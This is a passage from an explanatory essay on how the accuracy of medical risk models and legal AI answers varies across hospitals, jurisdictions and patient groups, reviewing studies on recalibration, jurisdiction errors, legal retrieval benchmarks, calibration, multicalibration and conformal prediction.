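The academic centre's recalibration worked less well at both smaller hospitals than at the centre itself. Recalibrating with only the smaller hospitals' own data brought the probabilities closer to the truth on average, but the results varied more between periods.

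Pooling the three hospitals' data provided enough cases, but the academic centre supplied between 88% and 97% of them, so the correction was almost the same as the centre's own. Pooling would be more useful among small hospitals with similar patients, though even together they might struggle to collect 15,000 cases.

The researchers also tried oversampling, which means drawing a hospital's own cases repeatedly until there are enough. This worked at the first smaller hospital but less well at the second, where each case would have had to be drawn about 17 times and the correction probably fitted chance patterns in its 905 cases. In a separate simulation with intensive care data, the researchers generated artificial patients resembling the real ones. Neural networks worked best for this, and the researchers suggest that such data could help small hospitals recalibrate.

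Neither method adds information about patients the hospital has never seen. If the 905 cases are unrepresentative, copies and imitations of them will be too. Artificial data worked in a simulation, which is a reason to try it, but a hospital would still need real outcomes to check the result.

Small hospitals can also aim for less than the guidelines require. Suppose 10% of a hospital's 905 patients return to hospital. The margin of error on that rate is about two percentage points either way, so the hospital could easily tell that a model's average prediction of 20% was far too high. It could then correct α and leave β unchanged. But it would have too few cases to check the probabilities closely within smaller groups of patients, where the rule of three soon limits what it can conclude.

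### What US health systems did in 2026

Most US health systems now do some testing of the AI they buy, but what they count as testing varies. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 health system leaders in May and June 2026 for a report by the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC and KLAS Research. Of the organisations that had adopted other companies' AI tools, 92% said they evaluated them. Only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated data platform or environment for doing so.

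Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted into staff routines, while others meant tracking its accuracy, bias and safety over time, which is much closer to recurring local validation. Leaders most often judged a tool's value by efficiency and productivity, ahead of clinical outcomes. The percentages are rough because they come from only 27 interviews. The most widely adopted tools were ones that write clinical notes, so the 92% does not measure how many hospitals test their prediction models on local patients.

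### Differences within one hospital

A hospital that does everything Van Calster's team recommend will know how well a model works on average for its own patients, but those patients still differ from each other as much as patients at different hospitals do. In the Massachusetts study, the sepsis model's AUROC for the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

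The signs of sepsis also vary between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined clinical measurements at a single institution and found that 95.1% had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect differences in patient numbers, since associations are harder to detect in smaller groups. But in some departments, several measurements that doctors routinely use to identify sepsis did not distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't.

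Age made a large difference at the Boston hospitals. Among patients without sepsis, the model correctly cleared 87.6% overall, 99.2% of those under 34, and only 67.8% of those over 69. Nearly one in three of the older patients without sepsis triggered a false alarm, compared with about one in eight overall.

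## Answers that are right in one jurisdiction and wrong in another

In law, the correct answer can change with the jurisdiction. Tenants in two states with different notice periods, for example, need different answers to the same question about notice. In medicine, a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next, but the correct answer for a given patient does not, so a tumour that is malignant in Leuven would also be malignant in Rome.

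This makes errors harder to correct and measure. A hospital can often improve a risk model by re-estimating two numbers from its own outcomes, but no such adjustment can correct an answer that gives the wrong state's notice period. Testing legal answers also requires a separate answer key for every jurisdiction, written by someone with legal training.

Four failures can make an answer wrong for the user's jurisdiction. The model may assume the wrong one. It may apply a rule that most jurisdictions share when the local rule is different. It may have poor information about the local law, a particular risk in small jurisdictions, or it may use outdated law. One answer can involve several of these failures, but they have different remedies.

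### One purchase under three laws

In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare how three legal systems treat a 16-year-old's purchase of a paid online membership that the family wants to get out of. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. Under German law, the contract may need the approval of the minor's legal representative, before or after the purchase. In California, the minor can cancel it.

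| | The parents refuse to approve | The parents approve, but the 16-year-old wants to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| China | No binding contract | The contract is binding |
| Germany | No binding contract | The contract is binding |
| California | The contract stands unless the 16-year-old cancels | The 16-year-old can cancel |

(The table ignores rights that adults have too, such as a cooling-off period for online purchases.)

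Suppose the mother lives in Los Angeles and asks a chatbot about the purchase in Chinese. If it tells her that the contract has no effect unless she ratifies it, the answer may be right in Shanghai but is wrong in California, where her refusal changes nothing and the power to cancel belongs to her child. If she approved the purchase at first and now regrets it, the same answer would lead her to think the family can't cancel, when her child still could.

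The jurisdiction also determines which other facts matter. Chinese law lets minors make purchases suited to their age without ratification, and German law generally upholds a purchase that a minor has paid for in full out of pocket money. A lawyer in either country would therefore ask what the membership cost and who paid for it, questions that matter much less in California.

### Assuming the wrong jurisdiction

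A model can tell the mother's language from her question, but not where she lives. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do in this situation. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "legal protections against discrimination". They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese developers.

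Every prompt ran three times: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator, who didn't know which model wrote each response, recorded the jurisdiction each one assumed. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the annotator on 83% of them.

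| Instruction | English prompts: US rules | English prompts: several countries or none | Chinese prompts: China's rules | Chinese prompts: several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of English responses and China's rules in 53.3% of Chinese responses. Without that instruction, most English responses compared several countries or stayed general, but the Chinese figure was about the same. In ordinary use, people who write in Chinese therefore risk getting an answer based on the wrong country's rules.

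The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules in 25% of its English responses and in none of its Chinese ones. All seven models shifted in the same direction between languages.

Real users usually write more than a noun phrase, and a mention of a city or a tax agency may be enough to identify the jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh also measured only which rules the models assumed, not whether anyone relied on the wrong ones. But they cite a Canadian business magazine's report that, during the 2026 tax season, accountants were correcting AI advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

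For many questions, an answer has to fit the user's state as well as their country, because tenancy, contract and employment rules all differ between US states. The annotator labelled a response "US" whether or not it suited the user's state, so a user in Nevada could receive a response labelled "US" that describes New York law.

This is the easiest of the four failures to prevent, because users can name their country and state. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location when it is missing, or begin by stating which jurisdiction they have assumed. Constant questions would be tiresome, especially for newcomers who may not know the official terms. Stating the assumption adds one sentence, and it would have shown the mother in Los Angeles that the answer was about another country.

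### Applying the common rule where the local rule differs

A model can give the wrong rule even when the right jurisdiction is named. Most US states will enforce a reasonable noncompete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival after leaving, but California refuses to enforce nearly all of them. If a model is trained on American legal writing, its training data will include the common rule far more often than California's.

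Suppose 40 states share one rule and the other 10 have a different one. A model that always applies the common rule is correct for 80% of the states and wrong for every user in the other 10. If a test takes most of its questions from standard textbooks, which concentrate on the common rule, the model's average score could be well above 80%.

In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (2026), Doyle and Tucker used this kind of variation to study whether models reason from a legal rule or rely on familiarity. For damages, noncompete agreements and hearsay (second-hand evidence), they compared three versions of a rule: one that most states have adopted, one that only a few have adopted, and one that they invented. In each prompt, they told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question and gave it one version of the rule with a short, straightforward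 set of facts. The correct outcome depended on which version applied.

The models did best with majority rules, worst with minority rules, and in between with invented ones. A model that reasoned from the rule should have done equally well with all three. If only familiarity mattered, the invented rules should have caused the most errors, because no state uses them. Doyle and Tucker conclude that performance depends partly on how closely a task resembles the training data, and that a common rule may interfere with a less common one that contradicts it.

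Interference doesn't fully explain the order, since the invented rules also led to different outcomes from the majority rule. Perhaps a real minority rule shares more vocabulary with the majority rule, which makes the model more likely to recall the majority rule, while an obviously artificial rule makes the model follow the text it is given. The experiment was also small, with only 8 to 12 sets of facts in each area of law, so one more error in an area changes a model's score there by roughly ten percentage points.

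Pasting the local statute into the prompt should help when the model doesn't know the rule. But a model can be given the correct minority rule and still reach the conclusion that follows from the majority rule, so the user has to check the conclusion against the local text.

### Knowing a small jurisdiction's law poorly

To compare a model's knowledge of the law in different places, researchers need questions of equal difficulty. Comparing whole legal codes doesn't work well, because codes differ in length and subject. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it.

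The researchers took 100 problems from Reddit posts by people seeking legal advice, divided equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They removed anything that revealed the original location, then set every problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three leading models from late 2024 had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. Two lawyers found the provisions and checked the summaries against them.

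| | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

A minor hallucination could be quite harmless, as when one model correctly said that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). A major one could make the answer useless, as when a model was asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before trial, and it described a rule about arrest warrants and cited a provision about appeals against losing parole. The lawyers graded the summaries, not the answers, so 61% is not the share of Sydney users who would have received wrong advice.

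The differences between cities are more informative than the error rates themselves, because all three cities had the same 100 problems. GPT-4o made major errors on 13% of the problems in Los Angeles and 38% in Sydney. Its average across the three cities would be 30%, which is too high for someone in Los Angeles and too low for someone in Sydney.

Within Australia, the models did worse with state law than with federal law. They cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times, with an error rate of 39%, and the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times, with a minor or major error in every answer. New South Wales has about 8 million people and California about 39 million, and Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions generate more online text about their laws for models to learn from.

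That is plausible, but three cities are too few to establish it. The models might also have done better in Los Angeles because Californian law is concentrated in a few large codes. But the answers for Sydney cited fewer different laws than the answers for London and still contained more errors, so the concentration of laws can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers asked each model every question ten times and evaluated its most common response. Hallucinations were less common when more of the ten responses were identical (rank correlation −0.89, and −0.94 for major hallucinations). These correlations describe groups of answers repeated equally often, so they do not give the chance that one repeated answer is correct.

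Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind. Yang and colleagues built their questions from 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, and set three tasks. In the first, the model is given the facts and one jurisdiction, and must give the correct conclusion. In the second, it must choose the correct set of three conclusions from several sets. In the third, it must match a conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction.

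| Model | One jurisdiction | Choose the correct set | Match all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 89.2% | 12.1% |

On the single-jurisdiction questions, the best models were almost equally accurate for every jurisdiction, but some weaker models were not. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, was right on 95% of the questions about China, 90% about California and 57% about Germany. Its overall accuracy of 80.5% is therefore a poor guide for a user asking about Germany.

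The near-perfect scores probably overstate accuracy somewhat. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other language models agreed on the answer and cited matching sources, and legal reviewers then checked it. Requiring the models to agree removes many of the questions that current models find hard, and lawyers are more likely to need help with those.

The low matching scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 was right about China 48% of the time, California 47% and Germany 51%, and it got all three right 44% of the time. So it usually got everything right or nearly everything wrong, which suggests that it had trouble with the format of the task. Llama-3.3-70B was right about California 78% of the time but about China only 42%, which looks more like confusion between legal systems. Even in the easiest task, the four commercial models in the table scored only between 46% and 61%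 for citing the right sources.

### Colombian law without a search engine

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. On 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90.5% of the time and the weakest model 57.7%.

The models did much worse when they had to write their own answers. No model averaged more than 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. Most of that score measures how closely the facts in the two answers match, so 0.451 does not mean that 45% of the answers were right. In a sample of 323 graded answers, a legal team judged 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, while the automated grader accepted only 8.8%. By either standard, a score of 90.5% on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to how often a written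 answer will be usable.

Many of the errors were in citations. On a subset of 350 questions, the 15 models cited a numbered legal provision 5,140 times. Of these citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% were to a provision that does not exist. A user who checked only whether each provision existed would therefore miss nearly all the bad citations. GPT-5.4 did much better than average, with 90.3% of its citations correct.

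An answer's relevance to the question was almost unrelated to its correctness, with a correlation of 0.08 across more than 11,000 written answers. Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of correctness either, because when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

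The study did not ask the models the same questions about a larger country, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Colombia's size or from its language. Curran and colleagues' design is better for that purpose. But for someone in Bogotá, the Colombian scores are more relevant than any result for California.

### Using law that has changed

When a legislature changes a notice period from 30 days to 60, an answer that was right on Monday can be wrong on Tuesday, with no gradual decline in accuracy for users to notice. By contrast, the heart surgery model EuroSCORE became less accurate over a decade, and a hospital that tracked its predictions could have noticed the change.

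Models know little or nothing about events after their training data ends. Only one of the 15 models in the Colombian study correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. The hardest question that needed a written answer was which judge wrote a 2025 ruling, and four of the ten hardest were about the article numbers of a 2022 statute on conciliation. But the models did almost as badly when asked who had decided a case in 2003, so they also struggle with exact details that few documents repeat.

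A model may also have been trained on the new rule but still give the old one, because many more documents describe the old one. The Californian deposit case is probably a mild example. The 21-day rule used to be in subsection (g)(1), and legal websites cited it there for years, which seems to be why the model cited the old subsection. The advice was still correct, but the same kind of error would have made it wrong if the legislature had changed the deadline itself.

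In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho reported that ChatGPT 4 and other public models hallucinated on at least 58% of questions about court cases, and that the rate varied by jurisdiction, court and period. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes that models did best on cases several years behind current doctrine and could fail on very old cases that still apply. The 58% figure is out of date for current models, but commentary on a ruling still takes years to accumulate, which is why the models did worse on recent cases.

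A model that can search the web or a legal database can find changes in the law made after its training cutoff. But search also returns old pages, and an outdated summary may look as authoritative as the amended statute.

### Searching the law of fifty states

Legal research companies now sell tools that survey the law of every US state. Most of them use retrieval, in which a program first searches a collection of legal texts and then gives the relevant passages to a language model. Retrieval should help with local law on which the model alone is unreliable, and with recent changes if the collection is up to date.

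Unemployment insurance is a good test because every state must address the same basic issues but can do so differently. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a 200-page comparison of the states' rules. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers. The best of the five models they tested answered 68% correctly. Retrieval improved the results substantially, but the models still misread the passages. Under one of Colorado's tests, for example, an employer is anyone who employs someone on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini read this test correctly but misread a federal provision with almost the same wording as requiring 20 weeks.

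In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial products and a university research tool called STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Most were about whether a given state had a particular kind of provision.

| Tool | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Share of actual provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier retrieval model | 66% | 57% | 81% |
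| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial products had similar accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. Westlaw AI found most of the provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right more often, but it missed 71% of the provisions. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Alabama has a statute that allows this and Alaska does not. Westlaw AI wrongly included Alaska, citing unrelated sections, and Lexis+ AI left out Alabama.

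STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and parent sections to each provision before it searches the statutes. That may explain much of its advantage, because a provision can mean something different without the definition it depends on. The comparison was not entirely even. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background information, and some of them had helped build STARA.

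The researchers found that many of STARA's apparent errors were omissions in the official answer key. The Department of Labor listed ten states with self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people start a business while still receiving benefits. STARA found nine of those states and five others. Of the five, Maryland and Vermont had active programmes, California and Washington had laws authorising a programme, and Minnesota had an equivalent programme under another name.

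Correcting such omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, a net gain of roughly 150 of the 1,647 questions. The 92% is not comparable with the commercial products' scores, because the corrections focused on STARA's apparent errors. A full review might have raised the other scores too, and might have lowered STARA's if some of its answers matched mistakes in the key. The uncorrected scores, 83% against 58% and 64%, are a fairer comparison.

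The episode also limits what any score on this benchmark can show. If an official survey by specialist lawyers contains this many omissions, the benchmark may mark a correct answer about a state as wrong, or give a tool credit for repeating the survey's mistake. A disputed answer can be settled only by checking the state's own law.

Questions that involve several jurisdictions are hard for lawyers as well. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialised legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 research questions from US law firms. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On the 14 questions that required the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, but ChatGPT's score was no different.

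Fourteen questions are too few to show that ChatGPT handles several jurisdictions better than its competitors, and the answers date from July 2025. The prompts also stated which jurisdictions to search, so the study did not test whether a tool could identify them itself, except by accident when one question named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four AI products, along with the lawyers, identified the mistake and answered under the correct law. Vals AI excluded that question from the scores, but the answers show that some models can detect when a prompt names the wrong jurisdiction.

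### Contextual errors in medicine

Medical answers can also be right in one place and wrong in another. Marinka Zitnik and colleagues (2026) use the term "contextual errors" for answers that look reasonable but do not fit the situation, which includes where the patient is treated and the medical specialty involved.

Whether a woman is due for breast cancer screening depends partly on where she lives. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. England's national programme sends its first invitation at around 50. If a 42-year-old woman in Leeds asks a chatbot whether she is due for screening, "yes" would be correct under the American guideline but wrong under England's programme. The drugs available also differ between countries. German doctors commonly prescribe the painkiller metamizole, which the United States withdrew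 from sale in the 1970s.

Whether an answer is right can also depend on the medical specialty. Suppose a patient who takes blood thinners after a heart procedure develops a bleeding ulcer. Advice for cardiologists will stress the danger of stopping the drugs, while advice for stomach specialists will stress controlling the bleeding. Each may be accurate for its intended patients, but this patient needs a doctor to weigh the two risks against each other.

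Contextual errors are harder to identify in medicine than in law. A Californian court will not apply German contract law to a purchase in Los Angeles just because the German rule seems better, but a doctor in Leeds may have good reason to follow American advice for a woman with a strong family history of breast cancer. A foreign guideline can rest on the same biology but weigh costs and benefits differently, so an answer based on it may be wrong about local practice and still be good medical advice.

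Standard medical tests rarely separate these possibilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score on US licensing questions shows that the model can give the answers American examiners expect, but it doesn't show how many of those answers would be wrong in England or Germany, or whether the model would change them if told where the patient lived.

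## What a confidence score or guarantee says about one output

Many AI systems attach a probability, a set of possible answers or a confidence rating to each output. The accuracy these indicate is still an average over a group of cases, even though they seem to describe that output alone. The group can be much more similar to the patient than the whole test set is.

### Calibrated probabilities

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

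E[Y | p(X) = v] = v

for every value v that the model outputs. Here p(X) is the stated probability for a patient with features X, and Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The left side is the share of patients with the condition among those given the estimate v.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and three models estimate everyone's risk.

| Model | Stated risks | Patients with the condition |
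|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 1,000 | 200 |
| B | 5% for 500, 35% for the other 500 | 25 and 175 |
| C | 0% for 800, 100% for the other 200 | 0 and 200 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated. Model A gives every patient the base rate, the frequency of the condition in the whole population, so it does not distinguish between patients. Model C is never wrong. One patient could get 20% from A, 35% from B and 0% from C without contradiction, because each model's figure is an average over a different group of patients.

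Calibration helps with decisions, because someone who knows only the model's figure can do no better than treat it as the patient's true risk. But the decisions may still be poor. If surgery is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, a surgeon relying on Model A should operate on all 1,000 patients, while one relying on Model B should operate on 500.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Errors in different groups can cancel out in an average. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients have diabetes. Of those, 140 (35%) have the condition, compared with 60 (10%) of the other 600. Model A's estimate of 20% matches the overall rate, but it is far too low for patients with diabetes and twice the actual rate for everyone else.

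Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. A model has to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. For each group S and each stated value v,

|v − E[p*]| ≤ α

where the average E covers the members of S to whom the model gives v, p* is a member's true probability given everything the model could know about them, and α is a small tolerance. The training procedure corrects the estimates for one group after another, much as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's method does for two models that disagree. Correcting an existing model in this way does not make it less accurate overall.

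The collection can be large enough to contain every group that four recorded features define, so nobody has to guess in advance that older diabetic smokers scanned on a portable machine will get poor predictions. In the simplest version of the analysis, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶), where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Doubling the number of groups adds little to this bound, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve the bound, but the groups must still be fairly large. Protecting every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample.

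People must also be able to identify a group before they know the outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that 80% was too high for her two sunny days, but nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. The same applies to a patient who turns out to be healthy after a stated risk of 80%.

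Multicalibration is a practical version of Dawid's test that uses a chosen collection of groups instead of every group the forecaster could pick out. It gives a patient a figure that is right on average for many of the groups they belong to. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that it can still miss groups outside the collection, and proposes looking for more groups in how the model has learned to sort cases.

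### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the most common version, which has four steps.

1. Train the model on some of the cases and hold back n others.
2. Give each held-out case a score for how badly the model did on it. For a diagnosis, the score might be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
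3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. This score is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a chest X-ray that the model rates as 60% pneumonia, 25% heart failure, 10% cancer and 5% normal, the set is pneumonia and heart failure.

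The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, its true label's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A bad model's lists still contain the true label 90% of the time, but they are long. The argument fails if the new patient comes from a hospital that differs from the one that supplied the held-out cases.

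The resulting guarantee is called marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the set for a patient with features X. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which fixes the features at that patient's own values x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but never right for patients under 25.

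A less extreme case shows how easily an average of 90% can mislead.

| | Patients | Sets containing the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Harder cases | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system's prediction sets include the true answer for 90% of patients overall, as guaranteed, but 84 of the 100 misses occur in one fifth of the patients. For a patient in that group, the set omits the true answer 42% of the time.

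*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) puts intervals around the predicted radiation dose at every point in a patient's body. One version guarantees coverage over the body as a whole, but not in any particular region, such as an organ next to the tumour. A stricter version sets the cut-off by the worst point in each patient. This guarantees coverage at any fixed point, averaged over patients, but one outlying point can widen the intervals everywhere.

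A prediction set lists possible outcomes without estimating the risk of each. If a patient's risk of a complication is 30%, a set with 90% coverage for such patients usually has to contain both "complication" and "no complication", so the doctor learns nothing from it. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) argues that doctors need an estimate of the 30% risk itself, with a statement of how uncertain that estimate is.

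### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each patient

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that when patients' features vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. No held-out patient shares a new patient's exact age, weight and blood results, so the data cannot rule out that people with those exact values have different outcomes from everyone else. A method that guarantees them 90% coverage without assumptions must allow for that possibility.

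Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this idea into a short proof. They take any features x and any outcome y, however implausible, and imagine a population identical to the real one, except that a tiny share ε of people have exactly the features x and the outcome y. Everyone with features x in this population has the outcome y, so a method with 90% conditional coverage must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time.

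But a sample of n people will probably include none of the extra ones. With 10,000 patients and an ε of one in a billion, the chance of drawing even one is at most nε, or 0.001%. The method almost always receives data that could equally have come from the real population, so it must include y for the real population too, at least 90% − nε of the time. Since ε can be as small as we like, that means at least 90%. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, so the method is no more informative than one that ignores the data and lists every possible outcome 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

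This holds even if the real population is well behaved, because the method must also work for populations that are not. It does not hold if the features take only a few values, each occurring many times in the data.

Barber's team asked whether a weaker guarantee might be possible, one that holds for every group above a certain size. A crude way to provide it is to raise overall coverage. If a system misses 2% of all patients, and every miss falls within one fifth of them, that fifth has a miss rate of 10%. So 98% coverage overall ensures at least 90% for every group that makes up at least a fifth of patients. To ensure at least 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth, the system needs 99.5% overall.

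Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this. The extra width of the interval depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal curve, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval, which some users might accept. If a few patients have extreme outcomes, it could be many times wider. Protecting groups of 1% would take 99.95% coverage overall, and the formula in step 3 needs at least 1,999 held-out cases to produce a cut-off for that.

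### Guarantees for groups named in advance

A hospital can get a guarantee for each group of cases if it chooses the groups beforehand. It sorts the held-out cases into these groups and calculates a separate cut-off for each. In the example above, the harder cases would get longer lists and the easier ones shorter lists, and both groups would have 90% coverage.

Each group needs enough held-out cases. According to Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, the coverage a hospital gets from one held-out sample varies around the target of 1 − α by roughly √(α(1 − α)/n), where n is the number of cases. For a 90% target, that is about three percentage points with 100 cases and one point with 1,000. With fewer than nine cases in a group, only a prediction set that contains every label guarantees 90% coverage.

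When a patient belongs to several groups, the method from Barber's team calculates a cut-off for each and uses the most cautious. For an 82-year-old scanned on a portable machine, that is the higher of the cut-offs for patients over 80 and for portable scans. The hospital no longer has to choose between the two reference classes, because the guarantee holds for both. It does not hold for patients over 80 who had portable scans, unless the hospital names them as a group and has data on enough of them. If the hospital names too rich a collection of groups for the data it has, the impossibility result applies again.

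Gibbs, Cherian and Candès generalise groups to weights. As Duchi explains, their method aims for

E[w(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every weighting w in a chosen family, where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if not. A weighting of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives coverage for that group. A smoother one might count patients more heavily the closer they are to 82. Duchi shows that a simpler calculation on the held-out cases comes about as close to this target as any method can.

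Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit the root mean square of the miss rate across different kinds of patients, where the ordinary guarantee limits only its mean. Squaring gives high miss rates more influence. In the example of 98% and 58% coverage, the mean miss rate is 10%, but the root mean square is √(0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42²), or 19%, so the system would fail a 10% limit. A fifth of the patients could have a miss rate of 50% under the ordinary guarantee, but at most 22% under this one. A group making up 1% of patients could still be missed every time. These figures apply the limit directly to each group, whereas the actual method averages the miss rate over similar patients before squaring it. Lee and Ren tested the method on simulations and on measurements of abalone (sea snails).

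Other recent work offers guarantees that are more specific to the individual but less certain. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes methods that improve the score, for instance by widening the predicted range for patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, from methods that give more weight to held-out cases resembling the new one. Their conditional coverage is approximate, or exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) obtains a bound for one patient's exact features, with length of hospital stay as an example, but the bound depends on outcomes changing smoothly between patients with similar features. That assumption is often reasonable, but a hospital can't verify it for combinations of features it has no data on.

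### Asking a language model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

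| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models but one of the worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration also depended on the subject. The models' average calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were too confident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of this difference may be due to chance, but a dermatologist can have more reason to trust a stated 95% than a public health doctor does.

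Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% as its confidence is as well calibrated, and as unhelpful, as Model A. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, which tested models on heart tracings, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. Both gaps are too small to help a doctor with a single tracing.

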